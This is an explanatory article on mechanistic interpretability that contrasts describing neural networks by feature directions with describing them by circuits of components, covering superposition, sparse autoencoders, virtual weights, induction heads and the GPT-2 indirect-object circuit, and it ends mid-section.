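# Features or circuits: how best to describe what a neural network computes

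## Two ways to describe what a network computes

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers can inspect every number inside a network, but there may be billions of them, and none is labeled. Researchers therefore have to group the numbers into pieces that a person can understand, and they have two main ways of doing this. One is to describe the network by its *features*, which are properties of the input or of the network's own processing, such as "this text is in French". The network represents each feature as a direction in a space of numbers. The other is to describe the network by its *circuits*, which are graphs whose nodes are parts of the network and whose edges show how those parts affect one another.

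The two descriptions are compatible, and a good deal of work uses both. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a circuit so that its nodes may be either components of the network or features. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), the various approaches describe the same computation at different scales and in different forms. But a researcher still has to choose where to start, and a bad choice can undermine the analysis. For example, according to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), studying a network one neuron at a time will fail, however carefully it is done, when the information lies in combinations of neurons.

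### The parts of a network

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of *weights*, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the *activations*, the numbers that the layers produce, change with the input. The activations at a layer form a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A *neuron* is a hidden unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies the nonlinear function, and outputs a single number. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

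The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this vector through a linear map and adds its own result back in. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez and colleagues write the update at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

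where h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention part has added its share. Unroll this, and the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have written. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it.

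The attention part of a layer consists of several *attention heads* that work in parallel. A head moves information between tokens. In these language models, it computes how strongly each token should draw on itself and on each earlier token, then carries a linear function of the source token's stream to the destination. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the heads' outputs add up, even though the usual code stacks them together, so a researcher can study each head separately. The other part of a layer, the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), handles one token at a time. It maps the stream linearly into a larger space, applies the nonlinear function there, and maps the result linearly back down. The coordinates of that larger space are the MLP's neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream.

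To find out what a part of a network does, researchers use *ablation*: they remove the part, or replace its output with some neutral value, and run the network again to see what changes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of a part in terms of causal inference, as the difference between some measure of the output when the part takes its natural value and the same measure when the experimenter sets it to another value. That value can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value the part takes on a different input where the right answer is the opposite one, so two people who ablate the same head with different replacement values have measured different things.

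### Directions and graphs

The feature description fits on one line. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state it roughly as follows: if features 1, 2, 3 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, x₃, then the activation vector is

x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction. This bundles together two claims. One is that activations come apart into features whose meanings do not depend on one another. The other is that each feature has a direction of its own. The second claim is weaker than it may look. Whether a text is in French is a complicated, nonlinear function of the text, and the formula concerns only how the answer appears in the activations once the network has worked it out. Nor does the formula limit the number of features to the number of dimensions. Networks may exceed it through *superposition*, in which the directions are not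 quite perpendicular.

The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but then "cat plus car" would qualify alongside "cat" and "car". They also considered limiting features to properties humans can understand, but a network that predicts protein structure might rely on a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed. They worked with a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

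The graph description represents the whole calculation as a *computational graph*, with nodes that compute values and edges that pass them on. A *circuit* is a subgraph that carries out a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish two ways to search for circuits. In one, researchers collect many prompts that exercise a capability, such as comparing two numbers, and look for a minimal set of attention heads and MLP layers that reproduces it. In the other, they take a single prompt and follow features through the network to the word it produces.

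A list of active features describes the network's state at one place, but it doesn't show where that state came from or which later parts depend on it. A graph of unlabelled nodes shows these dependencies, but the reader has to guess what the nodes' values mean.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, gave the field much of its vocabulary and covered both features and circuits. It made three deliberately speculative claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that features are connected by weights, forming circuits, where a circuit is a set of features together with the weighted edges between them in the original network. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different models.

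In their best-known case, the first two claims depended closely on each other, because the evidence for the feature came partly from the circuit. Some neurons in an early layer responded to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron preferring one orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concerned what the neurons respond to, for instance in natural photographs or synthetic drawings. The other three concerned connections. The weights from simpler detectors into a curve detector were positive along the shape of a curve where the orientations agreed, and negative where they were opposed. Later units that used the curve detectors detected shapes such as circles and spirals. And when the team set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, the resulting neurons closely mimicked the originals.

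This was easy because most of the directions in question were single neurons, so the edges were already in the network's weights. Other neurons had several meanings. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Researchers can look for directions other than single neurons, but then the architecture no longer supplies the nodes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the nodes of a feature graph may be more meaningful than those of a neuron graph, which are built in but may have several meanings, though feature nodes depend on the procedure the interpreter used to learn them.

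The disagreement is about which description comes first and what the nodes should be. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, say their team at Anthropic first identifies features and then builds circuits from them. Others start with the network's existing heads and layers and ablate them. These different approaches have made the word "circuit" confusing. A short forum post, *What is a circuit?*, came from someone who had understood a circuit to be a subgraph that researchers find by ablation, and had then noticed people using the word for a sequence of operations on features. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that "feature" and "circuit" also refer to different quantities in different research papers, which makes results hard to compare.

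### A change of coordinates

A very small network shows why the choice of nodes matters. It copies two inputs, x₁ and x₂, into a hidden layer, so that h = x, and outputs y = (h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂). In the network's graph, the first layer has two edges, since each hidden number depends on one input. The second has four, since each output depends on both hidden numbers.

We can also describe the same hidden vector by its coordinates a and b along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Then h = a(1, 1) + b(1, −1), where a = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/2. Each coordinate depends on both inputs, so the first layer has four edges. Since y = (2a, 2b), each output depends on only one coordinate, so the second layer has two edges. The network still computes the same function, but the two graphs place the mixing in different layers, and the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either graph.

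If the number of edges depends on the coordinates, one can look for the coordinates that give the fewest. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried this in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They discarded directions in which the activations hardly varied, then rotated the rest to line up with the directions the next layer was most sensitive to. At every layer of a small image classifier, the new coordinates needed fewer edges than principal components, the standard statistical choice, and 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within a tenth of a percentage point. One direction per layer carried nearly all of the distinction between animals and vehicles. When the team set the activations along that direction to their average for the true category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

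The method did not help much on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The team could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions in either coordinate system, but prediction error rose by an amount they call relatively large. Apart from a few directions that tracked position in the text, they could make little sense of the directions or the connections. Their method allowed at most one feature per dimension, so if the model has more features than dimensions, no rotation would have found them all. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a small number of edges as a sign that the nodes are the right ones.

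A nonlinear function limits the choice of coordinates. If the small network applies a ReLU to each hidden coordinate before computing y, the output depends on which coordinates are used. In the standard coordinates, the ReLU turns the hidden vector h = (1, −1) into (1, 0), and the output is (1, 1). In the other system, the same vector has a = 0 and b = 1, which the ReLU does not change, and the output is (0, 2).

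| Hidden coordinates | Edges in | Edges out | Output for h = (1, −1), no ReLU | Output with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 4 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Along (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 4 | 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

These are now two different functions. Even the sign of a direction matters. Replacing (1, −1) with (−1, 1) makes the second coordinate −1, which the ReLU sets to 0, so the output is (0, 0). In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) prove that the only invertible linear changes that give the same result whether applied before or after a ReLU are reorderings of the coordinates combined with positive rescalings. For GELU and SiLU, smoother functions that many language models use instead of ReLU, *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a stricter rule that allows only reorderings.

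A researcher can still describe the standard network in terms of a and b, but the ReLU step then no longer acts on each coordinate separately. For h = (1, −1), the standard ReLU changes a from 0 to ½ only because b was not zero, so the nonlinear step now needs its own edges between a and b.

Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a *privileged basis* when something in the architecture makes certain coordinates special in this way, and they normally reserve the word "neuron" for such coordinates. The hidden units of an MLP qualify, but the coordinates of the residual stream do not, because one could apply any invertible matrix to the stream's vectors, undo the change in the weights that read from it, and have an identical model with different coordinates. It therefore makes sense to ask what the seventeenth neuron of an MLP responds to, though the answer may be a jumble, while in theory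 the seventeenth coordinate of the stream is not special. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* starts from the finding that the stream's coordinates do turn out to be special in trained transformers, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that normalises each dimension separately.

### Virtual weights

In a transformer, two units many layers apart can influence each other through the residual stream although no single weight joins them. Elhage and colleagues showed how to compute the connection anyway. Suppose that the earlier unit, when active with strength one, adds the vector w to the stream. This is its *write vector*. The later unit responds to the stream according to its *read vector* r. If M is the product of any matrices that the signal passes through on the way, then the *virtual weight* between the two units is

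rᵀ M w

When the signal travels straight along the stream, M has no effect and the virtual weight is the dot product of the two vectors. When an attention head carries the signal from one token to another, M contains that head's matrices. The glossary of *Zoom In* gives much the same formula for two directions in neighbouring layers.

The formula can be applied to the small network without its ReLU, with M as the matrix from h to y. A hidden unit that writes along (1, 0) has virtual weights of 1 and 1 to the two outputs, while one that writes along (1, −1) has virtual weights of 0 and 2. M is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the write vectors. Once a researcher has chosen how each feature reads and writes, multiplication determines the edges between features, and the researcher can't adjust them to make them tidier.

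The multiplication requires each feature to have a read vector as well as a write vector, and the sum of directions given earlier supplies only one vector per feature. It also works only along linear paths, whereas attention patterns, normalisation and the MLPs' nonlinear functions all depend on the input. Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by studying one prompt at a time. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values for that prompt, and replace the MLPs with a *transcoder*, a second network with sparsely active hidden units that they train to imitate the MLPs. The influence of one feature on another is then the virtual weight multiplied by the strength of the first feature. The resulting graph shows which information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did.

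Virtual weights are also numerous. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Written as connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, the model has about 331 million virtual weights, because each pair of endpoints gets its own weight instead of sharing a 256-dimensional stream with all the others.

### Four tests

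Because so much depends on the choice of units, we need a way to judge the resulting description. Researchers repeatedly ask whether a description is faithful, short, unique and useful.

A faithful description must match how a network produces its output, not just the output itself. Ameisen and colleagues swapped their largest set of transcoder features into an 18-layer model and found that its most likely next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts. For a single prompt, they can make the outputs match exactly by adding back the remaining error, but the two models may still compute those outputs differently. To check, the researchers change a feature and compare how the rest of each model responds. They call the degree of agreement "mechanistic faithfulness".

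A description should also be short, but shortening it tends to make it less faithful. A complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. The graphs in *Circuit Tracing* can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the team prunes them, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. The pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

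A description is unique if a second researcher, working equally well, would arrive at the same one. The usual evidence does not establish this. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a learned set of feature directions that rebuilds the activations well is one good set, and an ablation that disrupts a behaviour shows that the ablated circuit mattered on the tested prompts. Neither result rules out another description that does equally well. If there are several, a statement such as "the network uses this feature" is partly about the method used to find the feature.

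Olah and colleagues remarked in 2020 that the field often judged its methods by whether they were useful, and less often by whether they produced true statements about a network. They wanted more emphasis on truth, and thought small circuits could provide it, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. More recently, some researchers have deliberately moved towards usefulness and measure their progress on practical tasks, an approach called pragmatic interpretability. A finding can meet one standard without meeting the other. Barez and colleagues cite a direction in the residual stream that researchers can use to make a language model refuse requests or stop refusing them. This gives researchers a way to control refusal, but the model may represent refusal in other ways too, and successful control does not show that anyone has found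 them all.

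## The case for feature directions

Supporters of the feature view think a language model can't have a separate neuron for every property, because text has far more properties worth tracking than any layer has neurons. A network that tracks many of them has to represent each property with several neurons and use each neuron for several properties. On this account, the neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars responds to both because it contributes to the directions for both.

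### Why directions

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent properties as directions. Its best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction.

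In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues argue that we should expect networks to represent features as directions. A neuron's weighted sum measures how well its input matches a template, so layers naturally produce strengths along directions. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if it lies along a direction, but would need help from further layers if the feature were stored nonlinearly. They also suggest that directions help a network to generalise from fewer examples.

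In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some concepts linearly, from a strong version, that they represent all concepts linearly. Steering experiments and simple linear classifiers support the weak version. Researchers have found models for which the strong version is false, so a list of directions may describe part of a network well and still leave something out.

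### More features than dimensions

A space with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions. Any further features must overlap with others, so when one feature is present, its neighbours also appear faintly present. Two mathematical facts reduce this problem. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Also, squeezing a long list of numbers into a short one normally destroys information, but one can often recover the long list if most of its entries are zero, a result known as compressed sensing.

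To find out whether training would produce such a packing, Elhage and colleagues built a very small network whose true features they knew, because they had made them up. It takes a list x of n feature strengths, squeezes it into a hidden vector h with fewer dimensions, and tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, so the entries of WᵀW are the dot products between directions. They determine how much each feature leaks into the readout of every other. The bias b adds a constant to each output. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more important features weighted more heavily. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1.

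Suppose there are three features and two hidden dimensions. We can place three arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other, like the spokes of a wheel. The dot product of any two is then −0.5. With the bias at zero, these are the results:

| Features present, x | WᵀWx | Output after ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
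| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

When one feature is present, the leakage into the other two is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the network recovers the input exactly. When two are present, each halves the other's recovered value. When all three are present, their arrows cancel out and the output is zero.

The alternative is to give two features perpendicular directions and drop the third, always guessing its average. If each feature is present at full strength with probability p, independently of the others, the triangle's expected error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³ and the alternative's is p(1 − p). When each feature is present 5% of the time, the triangle's error is about 0.004 and the alternative's is about 0.048, twelve times as much. When each is present half the time, the triangle does worse, at 0.56 against 0.25. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3.

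Overlap between two features does harm only when both are present, and the chance of that shrinks with the square of p, the probability that a feature is present. The loss from ignoring a feature shrinks only in proportion to p. So when features are rare, superposition does less harm than ignoring some of them, and most of the features a language model might represent (Hebrew text, a particular bridge, a division by zero) are rare.

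Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, it stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap positively, and the ReLU alone can't remove the resulting interference, so networks that use this shape also learn a slightly negative bias. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, because negative interference then counts as error too.

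It is much less clear how far this carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a quirk of their toy model, and real features differ in frequency and often occur together. The toy model also only stores features, while a useful network has to compute with them. In a second experiment, they trained a small network to compute absolute values and found that it could do so in superposition. They guessed that real networks noisily simulate much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. Computing with features does take more resources than storing them, though. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) recounts Adler and Shavit's proof that, for a broad class of tasks, computing m outputs in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters. The neuron bound still grows more slowly than the number of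 outputs, so it limits superposed computation without ruling it out.

The argument from polysemantic neurons to superposition also has a gap, since neurons can have several meanings for other reasons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls superposition a widely accepted explanation but notes that noise during training, or pressure towards sparse activations, can produce the same effect incidentally. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the example of a network with a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. The network must predict the next word in four equally common situations, each with a different correct answer. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network's average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the neuron with two meanings, even without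 superposition. This persuaded the team to stop trying to build language models free of polysemantic neurons and to look for feature directions in ordinary models instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

In a real network, nobody knows the matrix W. Researchers have a huge collection of activation vectors and guess that each is a sum of a few directions from a long list. They use a sparse autoencoder to try to find that list.

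It is a second, separate network with one wide hidden layer, which takes an activation vector h from the model and returns an approximation of it. The first half, the encoder, computes a strength for each entry i in the dictionary:

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector that detects the feature, and cᵢ is a threshold. The second half, the decoder, adds up the dictionary's directions dᵢ in those strengths, plus a constant vector:

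ĥ = b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

Training then adjusts all these numbers, over many activation vectors, to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h)‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. This term would not be enough on its own, because a dictionary with more entries than dimensions can rebuild the same vector in infinitely many ways. The second term penalises every active entry in proportion to its strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. The setting λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. This version of the loss comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which includes the length of dᵢ in the second term. Without it, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

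After training, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which an entry is active and proposes a label for it. The loss doesn't depend on these labels or on what the original model does with h afterwards.

Penalizing feature strengths makes the autoencoder underestimate them, so later designs select features in other ways. One design, TopK, keeps only the K strongest entries for each input. Another known side effect of the method is that many entries are "dead", meaning that they never activate.

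### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first tried the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors, and concentrated on one with 4,096 entries.

One of the researchers scored how interpretable features and neurons were, without knowing which each example came from. The examples covered the whole range of activation strengths, because polysemantic neurons often look interpretable if one sees only the inputs that activate them most. The scorer rated 412 ranges from 162 features and neurons, and the team regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the scorer couldn't even form a hypothesis. One scorer from the research team is weak evidence for a general claim, but an automated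 test also favored features. Claude used written explanations of features and neurons to guess whether each one made a given word more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%.

The best example in *Towards Monosemanticity* is a feature for Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron was equivalent, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When the researchers held such features at a high value, the model generated text matching their labels. A second model, trained from a different random starting point, had a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with this one's. Replacing the layer's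 activations with reconstructions from the full dictionary of features preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions.

Around the same time, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, starting from the same suspicion that superposition caused polysemantic neurons. The obvious worry was that a one-layer model may be an unusually easy case, because such a small model learns very little and its features affect the output almost linearly.

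Templeton and colleagues answered that worry in May 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Around 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were dead.

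There were millions of features, too many to read by hand, so another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well a feature's description fitted the text that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). For four features picked because they were easy to describe, strong activations matched the description well and weak ones matched it less well. Randomly chosen features also scored better than randomly chosen neurons. Some features were abstract. One responded to misspelled variables in Python, C and Scheme and to division by zero, but not to misspellings in English prose.

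The team then *steered* the model by fixing a feature at an artificial value while the model ran. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Turning up the code-error feature made it print an error message for a correct program. Turning the same feature far down made it respond to a faulty program with the output the program would have produced without the fault. When they switched on an addition feature while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, it answered 3 and said the function returns a sum.

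These effects are hard to explain if the labels are just stories about the data. The labels were based on what activates each feature, yet they also predicted what each feature does to the output. But Templeton and colleagues chose which examples to present. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1, an openly available model, using dictionaries built by others. Basic extraction and steering worked, but steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. They judge the method too unreliable for safety-critical uses.

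### What holds up in 2026

By October 2026 the literature was large enough for Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues to review 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). They distinguish four questions that enthusiasts for features tend to merge: whether an autoencoder recovers the true features, whether a feature's description is accurate, whether it reveals how the model computes, and whether it is useful for some task. They argue that success at one doesn't imply success at another.

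Feature recovery can be measured only on artificial data, where the true features are known, and it varies widely with the settings. In one experiment with 128 known features, a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 entries per input and 23.4% when it kept 50. Another method recovered all the features when its assumptions about how often they occur were right, and 3.9% when they were wrong. The true features of a language model are unknown, so nobody can tell from the reconstruction error whether recovery is good or poor.

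The triangle shows how an autoencoder can learn an entry that matches no single feature. When features 1 and 2 are both fully present, their arrows add up to an arrow of length one pointing directly away from feature 3. The autoencoder can reconstruct this vector perfectly with the entries for features 1 and 2, which incurs the sparsity penalty twice, or with a fourth entry pointing that way, which incurs it once. If the pair is common enough, the loss is lower with an entry for the combination. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise note that features that often occur together can change which dictionary training favours.

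The evidence for interpretability is better, provided that the test is strict. A description is good evidence if it predicts when a feature will activate on new text, including text chosen to mislead. Many published descriptions haven't passed such a test, and some fit unrelated features equally well. Results from randomised models are more worrying. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their small model, they could make little sense of the autoencoder's features, apart from those for single tokens. But Lamsiyah and colleagues cite later work by Heap and colleagues in which, in several settings, trained and randomised models got similar average scores on automated measures. A high average score may therefore partly reflect patterns in text that survive even in an untrained network. The Arabic feature's effect on the output is better evidence, because an autoencoder is never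 given the output.

The case for feature directions is weakest on faithfulness. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain why even a successful edit can mislead, using a three-number version of an argument by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose a network's hidden vector is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B, and its output is the sum of the second and third numbers, so 1 for A and 0 for B. The first number distinguishes A from B but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero on both inputs, so the difference in output comes entirely from the third. Now a researcher picks the direction (1, 1, 0) and copies A's component along it into B. B's vector becomes (1, 1, 0), and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The network doesn't use this direction to tell A from B, even though the direction tracks the difference between them and editing along it changes the output.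 The edit leaves the third number unchanged and instead uses information from the first, which the network ignores, to change the second, which is normally zero.

No one has shown that trained dictionaries commonly fail in this way. Some careful studies, such as those of how models match verbs to their subjects, test features and their errors together and support the view that features play a role in the computation. But steering results like the Golden Gate Bridge example can't establish such a role by themselves. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had no rigorous way to check whether their features captured the model's computations.

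Dictionaries also fail to capture part of a model's activations. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-entry dictionary, its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Much of the missing part can be predicted from the original activations, so it is not just random noise.

### Features before circuits

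Bricken and colleagues argue that understanding a network means understanding its parts and how they interact, so researchers need a dictionary that identifies the right parts before they turn to the graph. The number of possible states of a layer grows exponentially with its size, and nobody can survey them unless they break down into pieces that make sense separately.

Neurons with several meanings are poor units for describing a circuit, both because their edges mix those meanings and because a single feature is spread across many neurons. The Arabic feature, for example, has a coefficient of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. To learn from a neuron graph what the model does with Arabic text, someone would have to collect the edges from all 27 and separate out what each edge carries for the neuron's other meanings. They would also need the feature's direction to know which 27 neurons to look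 at. On this view, a graph of neurons contains all the information, but a person needs the dictionary of feature directions to read it.

The case for feature directions assumes that individual neurons are uninterpretable, which some researchers now dispute, and that we have found the right directions, which is far from certain. Sharkey and colleagues object that even a perfect dictionary of features would describe only the inputs and outputs of the computation, not the weights and nonlinear functions that carry it out.

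Two networks can have identical early layers, and so produce the same hidden vector for every input, even if one then adds the strengths of two features and the other subtracts them. An autoencoder trained on the hidden vectors gets the same data in both cases, so it can't distinguish the networks. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a feature's effects on the output can then serve as an independent check on its label. They are right, but it also means that the label and the effects have to be discovered separately, and the dictionary supplies only the label.

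Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features that mattered most to the answer, Sacramento, stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which looks very much like a chain of reasoning. But the team could not have picked out these five by how active they were. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal did the most damage to the answer. To find the others, the researchers had to measure each feature's effect on the answer. Even then, they could not tell how the features were connected. The model may have gone from the player to the team, then to the city and then to the state, or it may have reached California straight from Bryant's name. A dictionary for one layer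 can't show which route the model took, because it doesn't include the connections between features.

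## The case for a graph of the network's own parts

The list of features behind "Sacramento" didn't show how the model got from one feature to the next. Researchers who describe networks by their circuits think this is what needs explaining. A computation consists of parts acting on other parts, so an explanation of it has to include the connections between them.

Every transformer already has attention heads, MLP layers and fixed weights that link them, so researchers don't have to train a second network to find the nodes, and they avoid the reconstruction error it would introduce. They still have to decide how finely to divide the model. A node can be a whole MLP layer, an attention head, a head at one position in the text, or a single neuron. At any of these levels, each node is a part of the model itself, so researchers can remove it and see how the model's behavior changes.

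### What a head attends to and what it copies

An attention head has to settle which earlier tokens to draw on and what to take from them. Elhage and colleagues showed that separate matrices govern the two. Let xᵢ be the residual stream's vector at token i. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head scores how strongly token i should attend to token j as

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

A function called *softmax* exponentiates the scores for token i and divides each by their total, which gives attention weights Aᵢⱼ that are positive and add up to 1. The head then adds this to token i's stream:

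Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, and W_OV combines its value and output matrices. The *QK circuit* determines where the head attends, while the *OV circuit* determines what it copies from there and how that affects the output.

In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, the head's input is little more than the tokens themselves. Multiplying the two matrices by the model's input and output weights then gives two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives the attention score between any two tokens, and the OV table shows how attending to a token changes the prediction. Together they give rules such as "if *keep* appeared earlier and the current word is *in*, make *mind* more likely", which Elhage and colleagues call *skip-trigrams*.

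With about 50,000 tokens, a table has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read through, but the large entries can explain odd behaviour. For example, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because the QK table pairs "keep" with the current word, the OV table pairs "keep" with the next word, and no table links all three words. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models.

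### The induction head

In a model with two attention layers, a head can use what an earlier head wrote. The best-known result is the *induction head*, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text reads "Ada Quill opened the door. Then Ada", with one token per word. The model predicts "Quill" as follows:

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* at "Quill" attends one token back and copies information about "Ada" into the stream at "Quill".
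2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" looks for a position that follows an earlier "Ada".
3. "Quill" matches because of what the previous-token head wrote there, so the induction head attends to it.
4. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Quill", which makes that word more likely to come next.

Steps 1 to 3 depend on one connection between the heads, which can be calculated from the weights. If e is the vector for "Ada" and W′_OV is the previous-token head's OV matrix, the score that the second "Ada" gives to "Quill" includes the term

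eᵀ W_QK W′_OV e

This is a virtual weight, and it has to be large when the two tokens match. Elhage and colleagues tested this and found that the eigenvalues of the relevant matrices were mostly positive, which is good but imperfect evidence that a matrix maps tokens to themselves. They also gave the model repeated sequences of random tokens. The induction heads still found the right place, so they could not have been relying on which words usually go together.

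The attention patterns alone would have misled a researcher, because they show one head that looks one token back and another that finds the word that comes next, but not that the second head depends on the first. The calculation can also go wrong. Because of a software bug, the team first reported that the induction heads in their model drew on only one earlier head. The corrected figures showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens.

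These models had no MLPs, which hold two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model that nobody had simplified for the purpose. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The team measured the strength of this preference by the *logit difference*, the gap between the two names' scores before the model converts them into probabilities. The average was 3.56.

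To find the heads responsible, they developed *path patching* and used it to work backwards from the output. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's signal along a chosen path with the signal it would have produced if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the model's answer had depended on information carried along that path.

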